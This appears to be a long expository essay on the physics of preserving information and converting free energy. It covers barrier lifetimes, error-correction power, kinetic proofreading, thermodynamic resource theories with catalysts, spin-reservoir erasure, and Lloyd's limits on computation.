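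### Energy barriers

Graphite is a more stable form of carbon than diamond. Under ordinary conditions its free energy is about 2.9 kilojoules per mole lower, so diamond could turn into graphite without an outside supply of free energy. But diamond's atoms would first have to break strong bonds, and thermal motion at room temperature practically never provides enough energy to overcome this energy barrier.

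Flash memory, used in phones and memory sticks, also relies on a barrier. Each cell traps electrons on a conductor inside an insulator, where they stay for years without power. A computer's working memory stores bits as charge on tiny capacitors that leak, so its circuits have to rewrite every cell, typically every 64 milliseconds. Flash can hold the same data without continuous power, so the goal of keeping the data does not require it. Working memory needs it because it uses hardware designed to be quick to write.

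Thermal motion jolts a system at random, and the chance that one jolt carries it over a barrier of height E is about e^(−E/kT). With f attempts a second, the average time until it escapes is

t = e^(E/kT) / f.

With 10¹⁰ attempts a second, a barrier of 40 kT fails after about nine months and one of 60 kT after about 360 million years. A barrier's lifetime grows exponentially with its height, and every additional 2.3 kT multiplies it by ten. Building a higher barrier may take more free energy, but this energy is needed only once, during construction.

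A large memory needs somewhat higher barriers than a single bit does. Among 10¹² bits behind barriers of 60 kT, one fails about every three hours. Raising each barrier by 28 kT would bring the average wait for a failure back to 360 million years.

Temperature matters just as much, because the lifetime depends on the ratio of E to kT. In a fire at 600 kelvin, a barrier that was 60 kT high at 20 °C is only 29 kT high, and the state lasts about nine minutes. Halving the absolute temperature raises a barrier of 40 kT to 80 kT, and the state then lasts more than 10¹⁷ years. Keeping the state cold takes no power in a naturally cold place, but a refrigerator in a warm room needs power for as long as it runs.

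### What gets past a barrier

Quantum mechanics allows a particle to tunnel through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, give the chance per attempt as roughly

exp(−2r √(2mE) / ħ),

where m is the mass of whatever stores the bit, r the distance it has to cross, and ħ the reduced Planck constant, the basic constant of quantum mechanics. Temperature does not appear, so cooling does not help. Mass and distance do. An electron behind a room-temperature barrier of 60 kT that is one nanometre thick would escape within about 30 microseconds, at 10¹⁰ attempts a second. With ten nanometres of barrier it would stay for about 10³⁷ years.

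Shielding and spare copies protect a stored state against radiation better than a higher energy barrier does. A 60 kT barrier at room temperature is about 1.5 electronvolts high, whereas one cosmic-ray particle or radioactive decay can deposit millions of electronvolts. Writing to a flash cell also wears it out, because it forces electrons through the cell's insulator and gradually damages it. A cell that holds data for years may therefore survive only some thousands of rewrites.

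Even a solid block of metal does not keep its shape forever. Sandberg and colleagues cite the physicist Freeman Dyson's estimate that matter behaves as a liquid over about 10⁶⁵ years. The tunnelling formula gives this figure. If an iron atom has to cross a barrier about 1.4 electronvolts high and 0.05 nanometres wide to change places with its neighbours, the exponent in the formula is about −200, so the atom needs some 10⁸⁷ attempts. At 10¹⁴ vibrations a second, this takes about 10⁶⁵ years. Over such times a rock would flow into a sphere under its own gravity, and any message carved in it would disappear.

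Sandberg and colleagues also ask how reliable a memory could be if a civilisation built it from a whole supercluster of galaxies. Since matter comes in atoms, they put its capacity at about 10⁶⁹ bits. At the lowest temperature the universe will reach, the barriers around these "heavy" bits would be some 15 orders of magnitude higher than the minimum, so tunnelling would be extremely rare. The margin may be even larger, because they take the bond energy of diamond to be 1.9 kilojoules per mole, which appears to be the small energy difference between diamond and graphite. Pulling diamond's atoms apart takes about 715 kilojoules per mole. They conclude that the memory would still need repair, but at a very low rate.

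### Repairing errors

An agent can also protect a bit by storing three copies and reading the majority value. When each copy has a 1 per cent chance of having flipped, the majority is wrong only 0.03 per cent of the time. But flips accumulate until all three copies are random, so redundancy only delays the loss unless the agent repairs a flipped copy before a second one flips.

To make a repair, a circuit compares the three copies, records which one disagrees, if any, and flips it back. The copies now match again, but the entropy that noise added to them has moved into the record. The circuit cannot uncompute the record, because the error is gone from the copies, so clearing it requires free energy, by Landauer's principle. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of flipping between checks, the record has an average entropy of 0.24 bits.

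For any memory the minimum power for upkeep is therefore

P = r × h × kT ln 2,

where r is the number of errors per second and h the number of bits of entropy in the record per error. More than one bit is usually necessary, because the record has to specify where the error is. If each stored bit has a small, independent chance p of flipping between checks, the record's entropy is about p log₂(e/p) per stored bit, where e is 2.718. Dividing by p gives h = log₂(e/p).

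For 10¹² stored bits at 20 °C, including the redundant ones, with one check a second and thermal escapes as the only errors, the formula gives:

| Barrier | Average life of one bit | Errors in the whole memory | Minimum upkeep power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 kT | 9 months | 42,000 a second | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts |
| 60 kT | 360 million years | one every 3 hours | 1.3 × 10⁻²³ watts |
| 80 kT | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ years | one every 180,000 years | 4 × 10⁻³² watts |

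Preserving the data forever takes energy indefinitely, because the error rate never reaches zero, and the total grows in proportion to time. But the total can be very small. Maintaining the data behind 60 kT barriers for a billion years takes at least 4 × 10⁻⁷ joules, enough to lift a milligram of sand about four centimetres. Real checking circuits would use far more, though they could stay off nearly all the time, since a memory this stable hardly needs a check every century. An agent that keeps adding protection against ever rarer accidents would also use more, but because of how little risk it accepts rather than the physics of storage.

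The minimum also applies only if the eraser takes advantage of how rare errors are. An eraser that treated every entry in a 10¹²-bit record as random would need about 3 × 10⁻⁹ watts at one check per second, regardless of the height of the barriers.

### Quantum memories

Quantum computers need a lot of upkeep because barriers offer their states little protection. Their memory elements, called qubits, lose their states so quickly that the machine has to check them continually, as often as every microsecond for superconducting qubits. Reading a qubit directly would disturb it, so the machine uses a quantum code to spread the data over many qubits and measures only whether groups of them are consistent. A classical computer uses the results, called the syndrome, to work out what went wrong.

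Czartowski and Binder (2026), in *Energetic Costs of Subspace Quantum Error Correction*, call quantum error correction an entropy pump because it moves entropy from the data into a record. The minimum energy they derive is the amount Landauer's principle requires to reset that record. Preparing, encoding and correcting the qubits also use energy in practice, but much of that depends on the hardware.

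The minimum energy needed to erase the syndrome depends on how the machine stores it. Several different errors may call for the same correction, so a label for the correction can have less entropy than the raw measurements. Erasure takes the most energy when the machine erases the raw bits one by one without using the correlations between them, much as separate gates in an ordinary circuit dissipate extra heat when they clear correlated bits. When noise is low, bit-by-bit erasure takes less energy in codes whose measurements each involve fewer qubits.

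In practice, error correction takes far more energy than the Landauer limit. *Energetics of Fault-Tolerant Spin-Qubit Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that a machine with a million qubits would produce about 33 billion syndrome bits a second, and that decoding them would take about 100 kilowatts. Erasing that many random bits at 300 kelvin takes at least 10⁻¹⁰ watts, so the decoding would use about 10¹⁵ times the minimum. *CryoZip* (2026) puts the energy for sending one syndrome bit from a stage at 4 kelvin to room temperature at 0.92 picojoules, about 24 billion times the Landauer limit for erasing a bit at 4 kelvin.

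*The Threshold Theorem in Watts* (2026) cites a RAND working paper that estimates a whole quantum computer would draw about 6.25 watts per qubit, extrapolating from existing refrigerators. At that rate, a computer able to break one 2,048-bit encryption key would draw about 125 megawatts for about seven hours. Other full-system estimates vary by a factor of a thousand, depending on the design.

Upkeep can also cause the errors it is meant to fix. Bilokur, Gopalakrishnan and Majidy (2024), in *Thermodynamic limitations on fault-tolerant quantum computing*, model qubits on a slab with a refrigerator underneath. Each reset warms the slab, which causes more errors and so requires more frequent resets. The temperature settles if cooling is fast enough, but otherwise rises until error correction fails. In the model, cooling is fast enough for present superconducting hardware scaled up to ten million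 qubits. However, Bilokur and colleagues count only the Landauer heat. If reset circuits near the qubits release much more than that, they would need correspondingly stronger cooling.

Passive quantum storage might avoid some of this. Sandberg and colleagues mention that some codes may withstand a finite temperature by themselves, although rare thermal or tunnelling events could still damage the hardware.

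### Housekeeping heat

A river, a candle flame and a living cell can stay the same from one hour to the next while matter and energy flow through them. Physicists call this a nonequilibrium steady state, and it ends if the flow stops. At equilibrium, by contrast, every microscopic step happens as often as its reverse, a property called detailed balance.

Hatano and Sasa, in *Steady State Thermodynamics of Langevin Systems*, credit Yoshitsugu Oono and Marco Paniconi with dividing the heat from such systems into two parts. Excess heat comes from changing the state, and housekeeping heat is what the system gives off by staying in it. Ge (2009) writes in *Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics of Time-dependent Langevin Systems* that the housekeeping heat corresponds to the entropy production of the steady state, and that in living things it may come from chemical driving.

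Speck and Seifert, in *Integral fluctuation theorem for the housekeeping heat*, work out the case of a bead that a steady force pushes round a ring of fluid. The average rate of heat release is

γ⟨v²⟩,

where γ is the friction coefficient and v the average velocity of the bead at each point of the ring. The velocity at a point is the steady current of probability divided by the probability of finding the bead there. The brackets denote an average over the ring.

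Moving the half-micrometre bead one micrometre through water in one second took 2.3 kT. Keeping it circulating at that speed takes 2.3 kT every second. A bead that only jitters in a trap has zero average velocity at every point, so its housekeeping heat is zero.

Over a short time, the housekeeping heat Q can be negative, because random jolts may carry the bead against the force. Speck and Seifert proved that the average of exp(−Q/kT) over many runs is exactly 1, so the average of Q cannot be negative. Waiting or better protection can reduce the energy needed to maintain a barrier-protected bit, but not a circulating bead. For a given speed, only lower friction reduces the power the bead needs.

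### Copying genes accurately

Living things preserve their genes by copying them before the old molecules decay. When a cell copies DNA, the correct building block at each position binds more strongly than the wrong ones. If their binding free energies differ by Δ, binding alone leaves an error rate of about e^(−Δ/kT). *Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics in Biochemical Systems and Its Application* puts this rate at 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ for DNA, which corresponds to a Δ of about 9 to 12 kT. The actual error rate in organisms such as plants and animals is about 10⁻⁹.

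In *Kinetic Proofreading*, Hopfield (1974) proposed that copying machinery uses chemical fuel to get a second chance to reject wrong building blocks. After a block binds, the machinery uses the fuel to push it into an intermediate state, from which it can still fall off before it is added permanently. Wrong blocks fall off more readily than right ones. If one wrong block in 30,000 gets through each stage, about one in a billion gets through both. Without the fuel, the intermediate state would fill and empty in both directions, and the second stage would not filter out any more wrong blocks. Hopfield pointed out that fuel-burning reactions in DNA copying and protein synthesis that otherwise look useless have this function.

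Protein synthesis needs the extra accuracy too. *Many will enter, few will win* estimates that binding alone would put the wrong amino acid in more than 5 per cent of positions. A chain of 300 amino acids will be correct at least half the time only if the error rate is below 0.2 per cent. The measured rate is about 0.01 per cent, according to *Kinetic Proofreading Can Enhance Specificity in a Nonenzymatic DNA Strand Displacement Network*, so about 97 per cent of such chains have no errors.

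Biologists have usually described proofreading as a trade-off between speed, accuracy and energy. *Nonequilibrium Theory for Molecular Machine Design* argues that the trade-off is strict only near the limits of what the molecular machinery can do, and that elsewhere a well-placed barrier can improve one without harming the others. Proofreading still needs fuel, but this means that a cell's fuel use doesn't directly measure how accurately it copies.

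### Sensing and survival

*E. coli* finds food by detecting changes in chemical concentration. To do this over a wide range of concentrations, its receptors have to return to a standard level of activity after each change. In a model of the feedback network that restores this level, the power needed rises in proportion to the speed of adaptation but only with the logarithm of its accuracy. The model predicts that as cells run short of energy in a poor medium, they adapt more slowly but no less accurately, and measurements agree.

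Most of the energy a cell uses for sensing keeps the sensing system ready. In the model in *Thermodynamic Costs of Information Processing in Sensory Adaptation*, responding to one sudden change in concentration takes about a tenth of the energy the cell uses in the same time to sustain the system. During the response, the cell measures and erases less than one bit.

Some microbes beneath the seafloor survive on very little energy. In *Widespread energy limitation to life in global subseafloor sediments*, Bradley, Arndt and colleagues (2020) calculated how fast organic matter decays in sediments up to 2.6 million years old, then divided the energy released by the number of cells. The median is 3.3 × 10⁻²⁰ watts per cell, roughly the energy of one ATP molecule every two seconds. A dividing *E. coli*, on England's figures, releases heat nearly 40 million times as fast. All the microbes in these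 sediments together use 37 gigawatts. The deepest and oldest sediments provide as little as 2 × 10⁻²¹ watts per cell, according to *Sources and Fluxes of Organic Carbon and Energy to Microorganisms*.

These are modelled averages, not measurements of individual cells. When Bradley and colleagues varied the decay rates, energy yields and cell numbers, the median ranged from 1.4 to 10 × 10⁻²⁰ watts. It is also uncertain how many of the cells are fully maintaining themselves. *Ammonia-oxidizing archaea have similar power requirements in diverse marine oxic sediments* defines a cell's basal power requirement as the energy flux needed for the minimum functions that keep it metabolically active. If many cells in a sample are dormant, the active ones must use more than the average. Where power is lowest, death rates are typically high, so some cells may be dying slowly.

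The free energy needed to maintain an organism depends on whether the agent wants to keep it active or only preserve its structure. Laboratories store living cells in liquid nitrogen, where their chemistry all but stops, and revive them decades later. The frozen cells give off almost no housekeeping heat. The laboratory has to keep replacing the nitrogen because the room is warm, but in a sufficiently cold place, energy barriers would hold the cells' molecules in place without any supply of free energy.

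## Whether free energy is a single currency: resource theories and the many second laws

Premise 2 is that free energy in any form can be converted into what any goal needs. If so, an agent unsure of its future needs could stockpile whichever form was easiest to obtain. Thermodynamics supports this premise for large objects. At a fixed temperature, one state can turn into another if the second has less free energy, so comparing their free energies is enough to tell whether the conversion is possible. This rule fails for a single atom, and physicists have worked out in detail when it holds.

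### What is free and what is valuable

A resource theory is a way of working out what an agent with limited abilities can do. *Resource theory of quantum thermodynamics* (Ng and Woods, 2018) starts from two lists: the operations the agent can carry out freely, and the states it can freely obtain in any quantity. Any other state is a resource. From the two lists, physicists derive which states the agent can turn into which.

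The classic example is entanglement, a correlation between quantum systems that no classical systems can have. Alice and Bob, in distant laboratories, can do anything to their own particles and can talk by telephone. They can't create entanglement this way, so any they already share is valuable because they can use it, for instance, to teleport a quantum state.

In thermodynamics, the standard free operations are called thermal operations. The agent may:

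1. bring in any amount of matter that is in equilibrium at the temperature T of the bath;
2. carry out any process that exactly conserves the total energy;
3. discard whatever it no longer needs.

The theory can sensibly treat only matter in equilibrium at T as free. With an unlimited free supply of anything else as well, the agent could drive almost any change it liked, and nothing would be a scarce resource. The theory also places no limit on time, skill or machinery. A change that it forbids is therefore impossible for every agent that has only this bath to work with, but a change that it permits may still be far beyond any real agent.

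### Conditions for a currency

A currency is a set of standard resources, such as weights at different heights, in which an agent can price all the others. Krämer and del Rio (2016), in *Currencies in resource theories*, set out four conditions, here with "coins" for the standard resources and "goods" for the rest:

1. Order: the agent can turn a coin into any coin of equal or lower value, but never into one of higher value.
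2. Universality: some coin buys each good, and the agent can sell each good for some coin, possibly a worthless one.
3. Independence: the agent can exchange its coins without disturbing the goods.
4. Fairness: a conversion has the same price however many coins the agent holds.

The first two conditions give every good two prices. Its cost is the value of the least valuable coin that buys it, and its yield is the value of the most valuable coin the agent can get by selling it. The cost is never below the yield, because otherwise the agent could multiply its coins by buying and reselling.

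If the yield of A is greater than the cost of B, the agent can exchange A for currency and use the currency to obtain B. If A has a lower cost or a lower yield than B, A cannot be converted into B. In the remaining cases, cost and yield don't determine whether a conversion exists. Krämer and del Rio call a currency tight for resources whose cost and yield are equal. Each such resource has a single value, and comparing two values is enough to tell whether one resource can be converted into the other. If the currency is also fair, the amount of currency left over after a conversion is the difference between the two values.

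The fairness condition rules out goods that produce coins without being used up. Krämer and del Rio compare such a good to a house let to a reliable tenant, which brings in money every month for an owner rich enough to have bought it. If the currency were fair, such a good would produce coins for everyone, and the coins could no longer be ranked.

The strongest form of Premise 2 requires free energy to be a tight currency for everything an agent could want. Krämer and del Rio accept that work is a tight currency in macroscopic thermodynamics, assuming ideal reversible processes, but they add that most quantum resource theories have no known currency that is tight for all their resources.

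### Four states of equal energy

Suppose a particle is in one of four compartments, all with the same energy. It is in the first with probability 0.9 and in each of the others with probability 0.033. The agent wants it to be in the first or second, with probability 0.5 each. Because the energies are equal, only the entropy affects the free energy. The entropy would rise from 0.63 bits to 1 bit, so the usual second law permits the change.

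No thermal operation can bring it about. When the compartments have equal energy, anything the agent does with the help of the bath amounts to shuffling them at random. Shuffling cannot concentrate probability, so the probability of the likeliest compartment cannot increase, and neither can the combined probability of the likeliest two or three. Physicists call this condition majorization. The likeliest two compartments start with a combined probability of 0.933, which the agent wants to raise to 1.

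### Borrowing a catalyst

The agent may be able to do more by borrowing another system, called a catalyst, and returning it unchanged. *Catalysis in Quantum Information Theory* (Lipka-Bartosik, Wilming and Ng, 2024) illustrates the idea with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one rod to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. This is impossible with only two rods but possible with a third, which is empty at the start and at the end.

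Brandão, Horodecki and colleagues (2013), in *The second laws of quantum thermodynamics*, repeat an example from earlier work on entanglement. The agent wants to turn the probabilities (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0) into (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1). Shuffling alone fails, because the likeliest two would have to go from 0.75 to 0.8. The agent then borrows a system with two states, whose probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The two systems together have eight states, and their combined probabilities, counted from the likeliest down, are as follows:

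| Number of states counted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1 |

No total rises, so the change is now possible, and the borrowed system ends with the same probabilities as before.

### A family of second laws

Brandão and colleagues worked out what an agent can do if it may borrow any catalyst it likes. They define a free energy for every number α from zero upwards:

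F_α = F_eq + kT × (1/(α − 1)) ln Σ p^α p_eq^(1−α),

where p_eq are the equilibrium probabilities and F_eq is the free energy at equilibrium. As α approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary free energy. For states without quantum superpositions of different energies, the agent can make a change if and only if none of these free energies rises. The ordinary second law is one condition among infinitely many.

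When all energies are equal, the conditions require that none of the entropies

H_α = (1/(1 − α)) log₂ Σ p^α

falls. A low α gives weight to how many states are possible at all, and a high α gives weight to the likeliest state. For the particle in four compartments, the entropies in bits are:

| α | Before | After | Does this law permit the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | No |
| 0.5 | 1.16 | 1 | No |
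| 1 | 0.63 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1 | Yes |
| Infinite | 0.15 | 1 | Yes |

So no catalyst helps, provided that the agent returns it unchanged and uncorrelated with the particle. The law for α = 0 depends on whether a probability is exactly zero, so it would no longer forbid the transformation if the agent accepted a one-in-a-billion chance of finding the particle in the last two compartments. The laws for α between zero and about 0.62 would still forbid it.

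At one end of the family, F₀ − F_eq is the most work that an agent can be certain of extracting from a state. At the other end, F_∞ − F_eq is the least work that is certain to be enough to create it. For the particle at the start, these are zero and 1.85 kT ln 2, while the ordinary free energy gives 1.37 kT ln 2. An agent therefore needs much more work to be sure of creating the state than it can be sure of extracting from it, so a single free energy value cannot give both amounts. Similarly, the demon with the faulty detector gained work on average but could not be sure of gaining any in a single cycle.

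### Large numbers restore the single law

A thousand such particles have 4¹⁰⁰⁰, or 2²⁰⁰⁰, possible arrangements, but nearly always only about a hundred of the particles are outside their first compartment. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ arrangements have 178 or fewer particles outside. The agent can spread these evenly over the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ arrangements in which every particle is in its first or second compartment, which is the result it wanted. It fails only when 179 or more particles are outside, which happens less than once in a trillion attempts.

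As the number of independent particles grows, all the free energies per particle approach the ordinary one, provided the agent accepts a tiny chance of failure. The gap between the work needed to create a store and the work it yields grows only as the square root of the number of particles. For a mole of them, the gap is a few parts in a trillion of the total. Fuels, batteries and warm objects contain enormous numbers of particles, so the extra laws barely weaken premise 2 for any store an agent would gather. Brandão and colleagues note that the extra laws still apply to large systems whose parts interact over long distances, because those parts don't average out independently.

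### A catalyst that remembers

The single law can also hold for just one system. Müller (2017), in *Correlating thermal machines and the second law at the nanoscale*, dropped the assumption that the catalyst must end up uncorrelated with the system it acted on, but still required the catalyst's own state to be exactly the same at the end as at the start. A machine that acts on each particle in a stream only once can tolerate such correlations.

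Müller proved that, for states without quantum superpositions of different energies, the agent can then get as close as it likes to the state it wants if and only if that state's ordinary free energy is no higher than the starting state's. The correlation can be as small as the agent likes, though generally not zero. The change that was impossible for the particle in four compartments becomes possible to any accuracy short of perfection.

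The other laws still apply to the system and catalyst together. But when two systems are correlated, the pair's entropy is guaranteed not to exceed the sum of their individual entropies only for α = 0 and α = 1. So only those two laws carry over to the system alone, and allowing even a tiny error removes the law for α = 0.

One of Müller's examples is an atom with two energy levels, kT ln 2 apart. At equilibrium it is in the lower level two thirds of the time, and the agent wants to make the two levels equally likely. This change raises the ordinary free energy by only 0.06 kT. If the catalyst must end up uncorrelated with the atom, the agent has to supply 0.4 kT of work, however large the catalyst is. If the two may end up correlated, the agent needs only 0.26 kT with a two-state catalyst, and larger catalysts bring the work as close to 0.06 kT as the agent likes.

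The catalysts in the general proof can be extremely large, and each suits one particular change. Extracting work from a state is also harder than using work to create one. To store the extracted work in a level of exactly known energy, Müller's method needs a further system to absorb entropy of order zero. That system very probably, but not certainly, returns to its original state, so the method eventually fails over many cycles. He conjectured that a better method exists and left it as an open problem.

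Brandão and colleagues show that if the catalyst may return with a fixed error, however small, instead of exactly unchanged, the agent can make any change, and can even pump heat from a cold body to a hot one without work. A big enough catalyst can supply what the change needs while hardly changing itself. Physicists call this embezzling, and the agent is in fact using up the catalyst. If the permitted error must shrink in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the catalyst's number of states, the ordinary second law applies again.

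### Superpositions and reversible theories

A quantum system can be in a superposition of two energies. This differs from having one energy or the other with some probability, because a superposition has a definite phase relation between the two, called coherence. An operation that conserves energy cannot create coherence from nothing, so coherence could have been a second resource that free energy does not provide.

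Naoto Shiraishi and Ryuji Takagi show in *Recovery of the second law in fully quantum thermodynamics* that an agent with a catalyst can turn one state into another, as accurately as it likes, if and only if the free energy does not rise. The catalyst may end up slightly correlated with the system. The theorem's only condition is that wherever the target has coherence between two energies, the difference between them must be a sum or difference of gaps at which the starting state has coherence. For example, coherence at gaps of 1 and √2 in the starting state allows coherence at a gap of 1 + √2 in the target.

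The condition does not depend on how much coherence the starting state has, because the method extracts a little coherence and reuses it repeatedly. Almost every randomly chosen state satisfies the condition. A state with no coherence cannot become coherent, however much free energy it has.

The catalyst in the proof contains many other systems of the same kind and a label for how many are still in their starting state. If all of them are in that state when a new system arrives, the machine converts the whole batch at once. Otherwise it only passes systems along and updates the label. Averaged over the possible labels, the catalyst's state does not change. This lets a single system benefit from a conversion that works only in bulk.

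Shiraishi and Takagi conclude that quantum thermodynamics is a reversible theory, meaning that an agent can convert between any two states by using a storage system to make up the difference in free energy. The storage gains the free energy released when the first state becomes the second, and the agent can later reverse both changes. Any sufficiently large system can serve as the storage. A tight currency needs this reversibility, because the amount gained from a conversion must equal the amount needed to undo it. Entanglement theory lacks this property, so conversions there generally lose something.

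The result shows what is possible in principle. It applies in both directions only between states that satisfy the coherence condition both ways, and it assumes the agent can freely use a suitable catalyst for every conversion. Müller's open problem about storing work also matters, because a battery that becomes correlated with the machine may interfere with later cycles.

### Paying with spin

Thermal operations conserve energy, but nature also conserves other quantities, such as angular momentum. An electron has an intrinsic angular momentum, called spin, which is either up or down along a chosen axis. The two values differ by ħ, the reduced Planck constant. Without a magnetic field, the two spin states have the same energy.

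Vaccaro and Barnett (2010), in *Information erasure without an energy cost*, designed an eraser for a memory that stores a bit as the direction of a spin, with down for 0. The heat bath is replaced by a large reservoir of spins that are mostly down. If one in ten is up, the erasure works like this:

1. The memory spin exchanges angular momentum with the reservoir until it too is up with probability 1/10.
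2. A controlled NOT copies its value into a fresh spin that starts down. The two spins are now both up or both down.
3. The pair exchanges angular momentum with the reservoir. Both being up would take twice as much angular momentum as one, so the probability drops to 1/82.
4. The agent adds more fresh spins in the same way. With three spins the probability is 1/730, and it soon becomes negligible.

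No step takes any energy, because all the states have the same energy. The agent must instead supply angular momentum, at least (ln 2)/γ per random bit when the memory's own initial spin is included. The quantity 1/γ measures how mixed the reservoir is and replaces kT in Landauer's bound. With one reservoir spin in ten up, the minimum is 0.32ħ and the procedure uses 0.61ħ. With four in ten up, the minimum is 1.71ħ and the procedure uses 1.97ħ. The procedure uses more than the minimum because it can separate the two memory states only in steps of ħ, whereas a thermal eraser can separate them gradually.

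In a real device, stray magnetic fields would give spin up and spin down slightly different energies. In a field of one microtesla, an electron's two levels are about 1.9 × 10⁻²⁹ joules apart, so the energy needed would still be less than a hundred-millionth of kT ln 2 at room temperature. The agent would have to finish before the spins reached equilibrium with the surrounding heat, and Vaccaro and Barnett acknowledge that such a device would take great effort to build. *Beyond Landauer erasure* (2013) concludes more generally that erasure uses up whatever quantity distinguishes a 0 from a 1.

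Erasing memory without energy still uses up a resource. A demon that keeps its memory in spins could turn heat from a single bath into work and erase the memory with the spin reservoir, but the reservoir's entropy would rise. Each reservoir spin starts with 0.47 bits of entropy out of a possible 1, so the reservoir is a fuel, like a partly random tape. The reservoir would not count as a free resource under the rules for thermal operations either, because spins in equilibrium with a heat bath and no magnetic field are up half the time and so have the full 1 bit of entropy.

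A spin reservoir also runs down with use. Croucher and Vaccaro (2021), in *Memory erasure with finite-sized spin reservoir*, calculate that a finite reservoir erases less information than an infinite one, and examine how its performance worsens as an agent reuses it on successive memories. Vaccaro and Barnett accordingly restate the second law in terms of entropy alone, so that no machine can obtain work by lowering the total entropy of everything involved.

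### Exchange rates between conserved quantities

An agent could pay partly in energy and partly in spin. *Thermodynamics of memory erasure via a spin reservoir* (2020) suggests new kinds of heat engines and batteries that use several conserved quantities. Rodrigues and Lutz (2025), in *Far-from-equilibrium thermodynamics of non-Abelian thermal states*, give the general rule. If a reservoir exchanges several quantities with a system and all of them can have definite values at once, then

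λ₁W₁ + λ₂W₂ + … ≥ ΔΦ,

where W₁, W₂ and so on are the amounts that the agent supplies. ΔΦ is the rise in the system's free entropy, which is a pure number, and each λ is a property of the reservoir called an affinity. For energy, λ is 1/kT. If energy is the only such quantity, multiplying the rule by kT gives W ≥ ΔF, the ordinary law.

The affinities act as exchange rates. In a reservoir at 300 kelvin with one spin in ten up, λ for spin is 2.2/ħ, so one ħ of angular momentum counts for as much as 2.2 kT of energy, or 9.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A different reservoir would have a different rate, and a finite reservoir's rate would drift as the agent used it up.

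Some conserved quantities, such as the spins along three perpendicular axes, do not commute, which means they cannot all have definite values at once. For such quantities, Rodrigues and Lutz derive an extra term in both the energy balance and the second law. Without this term, both laws would seem to fail. They calculate its effect for two interacting spins that initially point in different directions. For some angles between them, more spin flows per unit of entropy produced than in the ordinary case, and when the agent also varies a field acting on one spin, it can extract work that it could not if the directions matched.

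Rodrigues and Lutz suggest that non-commuting quantities may be a useful resource. The gain comes from coherence already in the initial states, so an agent would have to prepare that coherence first. In their calculation, average entropy production is never negative, so entropy can still serve as the common measure.

### Bits or joules

For an agent with one heat bath at a constant temperature, energy and negentropy are interchangeable at kT ln 2 per bit, and joules are the more familiar unit. When the temperature can change, the better unit depends on the task, because a joule is equivalent to about a hundred times as many bits at 3 kelvin as at 293. Energy is the better unit for moving and lifting things, since lifting a weight takes the same number of joules at any temperature. Negentropy is better for computing, correcting errors and storing data. For example, blanking a drive full of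 random data takes the same number of bits at any temperature, but the minimum work at 3 kelvin is about a hundredth of what it is at 293.

Negentropy is also the better unit when an agent can use a resource other than energy. Erasing a memory without using energy still uses at least one bit of negentropy for each random bit erased. As with the hot iron in the cooler room, counting the bits requires specifying what the reservoir can exchange and with what. If its total spin is fixed, a reservoir with one spin in ten up already has as much entropy as it can. It has negentropy only when counted together with something it can pass spin to, such as the memory being erased.

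Premise 2 holds in a limited form. Stores of ordinary size that share the agent's surroundings can be converted into one another at definite rates, with losses that ideal equipment could make arbitrarily small. But the value of a joule or a bit depends on those surroundings, so an agent that stockpiles one form for use elsewhere or much later cannot assume that today's rate will apply.

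## Limits that free energy cannot lift: time, memory, matter and knowledge

An ideal reversible computer uses up very little free energy, but it still needs time, memory and some energy in its working parts. An agent that wants to build something needs particular kinds of matter, and it can only use what it knows how to use. If an agent cannot use free energy to obtain these things, then free energy is one universal resource among several.

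### Energy held and energy spent

A process can use energy up, as burning uses up fuel, or only tie it up for a while, as someone working in a workshop occupies the space. A logic gate needs energy to switch, but Lloyd points out in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that it can borrow the energy from a battery and return it afterwards.

The energy that a system holds limits how fast it can change. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, consider how soon a quantum system can reach a state that a measurement could distinguish from its present one with certainty. If the system has energy Eₙ with probability pₙ, the overlap between the two states after a time t is

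S(t) = Σ pₙ exp(−iEₙt/ħ),

and the states are fully distinct when S is zero. For any x ≥ 0, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Putting Eₙt/ħ for x and averaging gives

Re S ≥ 1 − 2Et/(πħ) + (2/π) Im S,

where E is the average energy above the lowest the system can have. When S is zero, both its real and imaginary parts vanish, so t must be at least πħ/(2E). The system can therefore make at most

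2E/(πħ)

changes a second, or about 6 × 10³³ for each joule it holds. That rate applies to flipping back and forth between two states. A long sequence of different states can go only half as fast.

A machine that flips a bit 10¹⁵ times a second must hold at least 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about the energy of one photon of near-infrared light. It can reuse this energy indefinitely, but energy can still be scarce because two machines cannot hold the same joule at once.

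### A one-kilogram computer

Lloyd applied this limit to a computer with a mass of one kilogram. If all of its mass were available as energy, it would hold 9 × 10¹⁶ joules and could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Its memory would depend on what form the kilogram took:

| Form of the kilogram | Memory in bits | Operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter, one bit per atomic nucleus | 10²⁵ | 10⁴⁰ |
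| Radiation filling one litre | 2.1 × 10³¹ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Black hole | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ |

The radiation would be at 590 million kelvin, and Lloyd compares it to a thermonuclear explosion. The black hole would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, and physicists do not yet have the theory of quantum gravity they would need to tell whether anyone could read an answer from it. Ordinary computers are far slower because nearly all of their energy is in the mass of their particles and is not used for computing.

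If the one-litre computer ran at full speed and one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors through its surface would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. Lloyd concludes that such a machine would have to run more slowly.

More energy does not make signals travel faster, either. Each bit in the litre of radiation could flip about ten billion times while a signal crossed the machine at the speed of light, so a task whose parts have to wait for signals from one another would gain little from faster flips.

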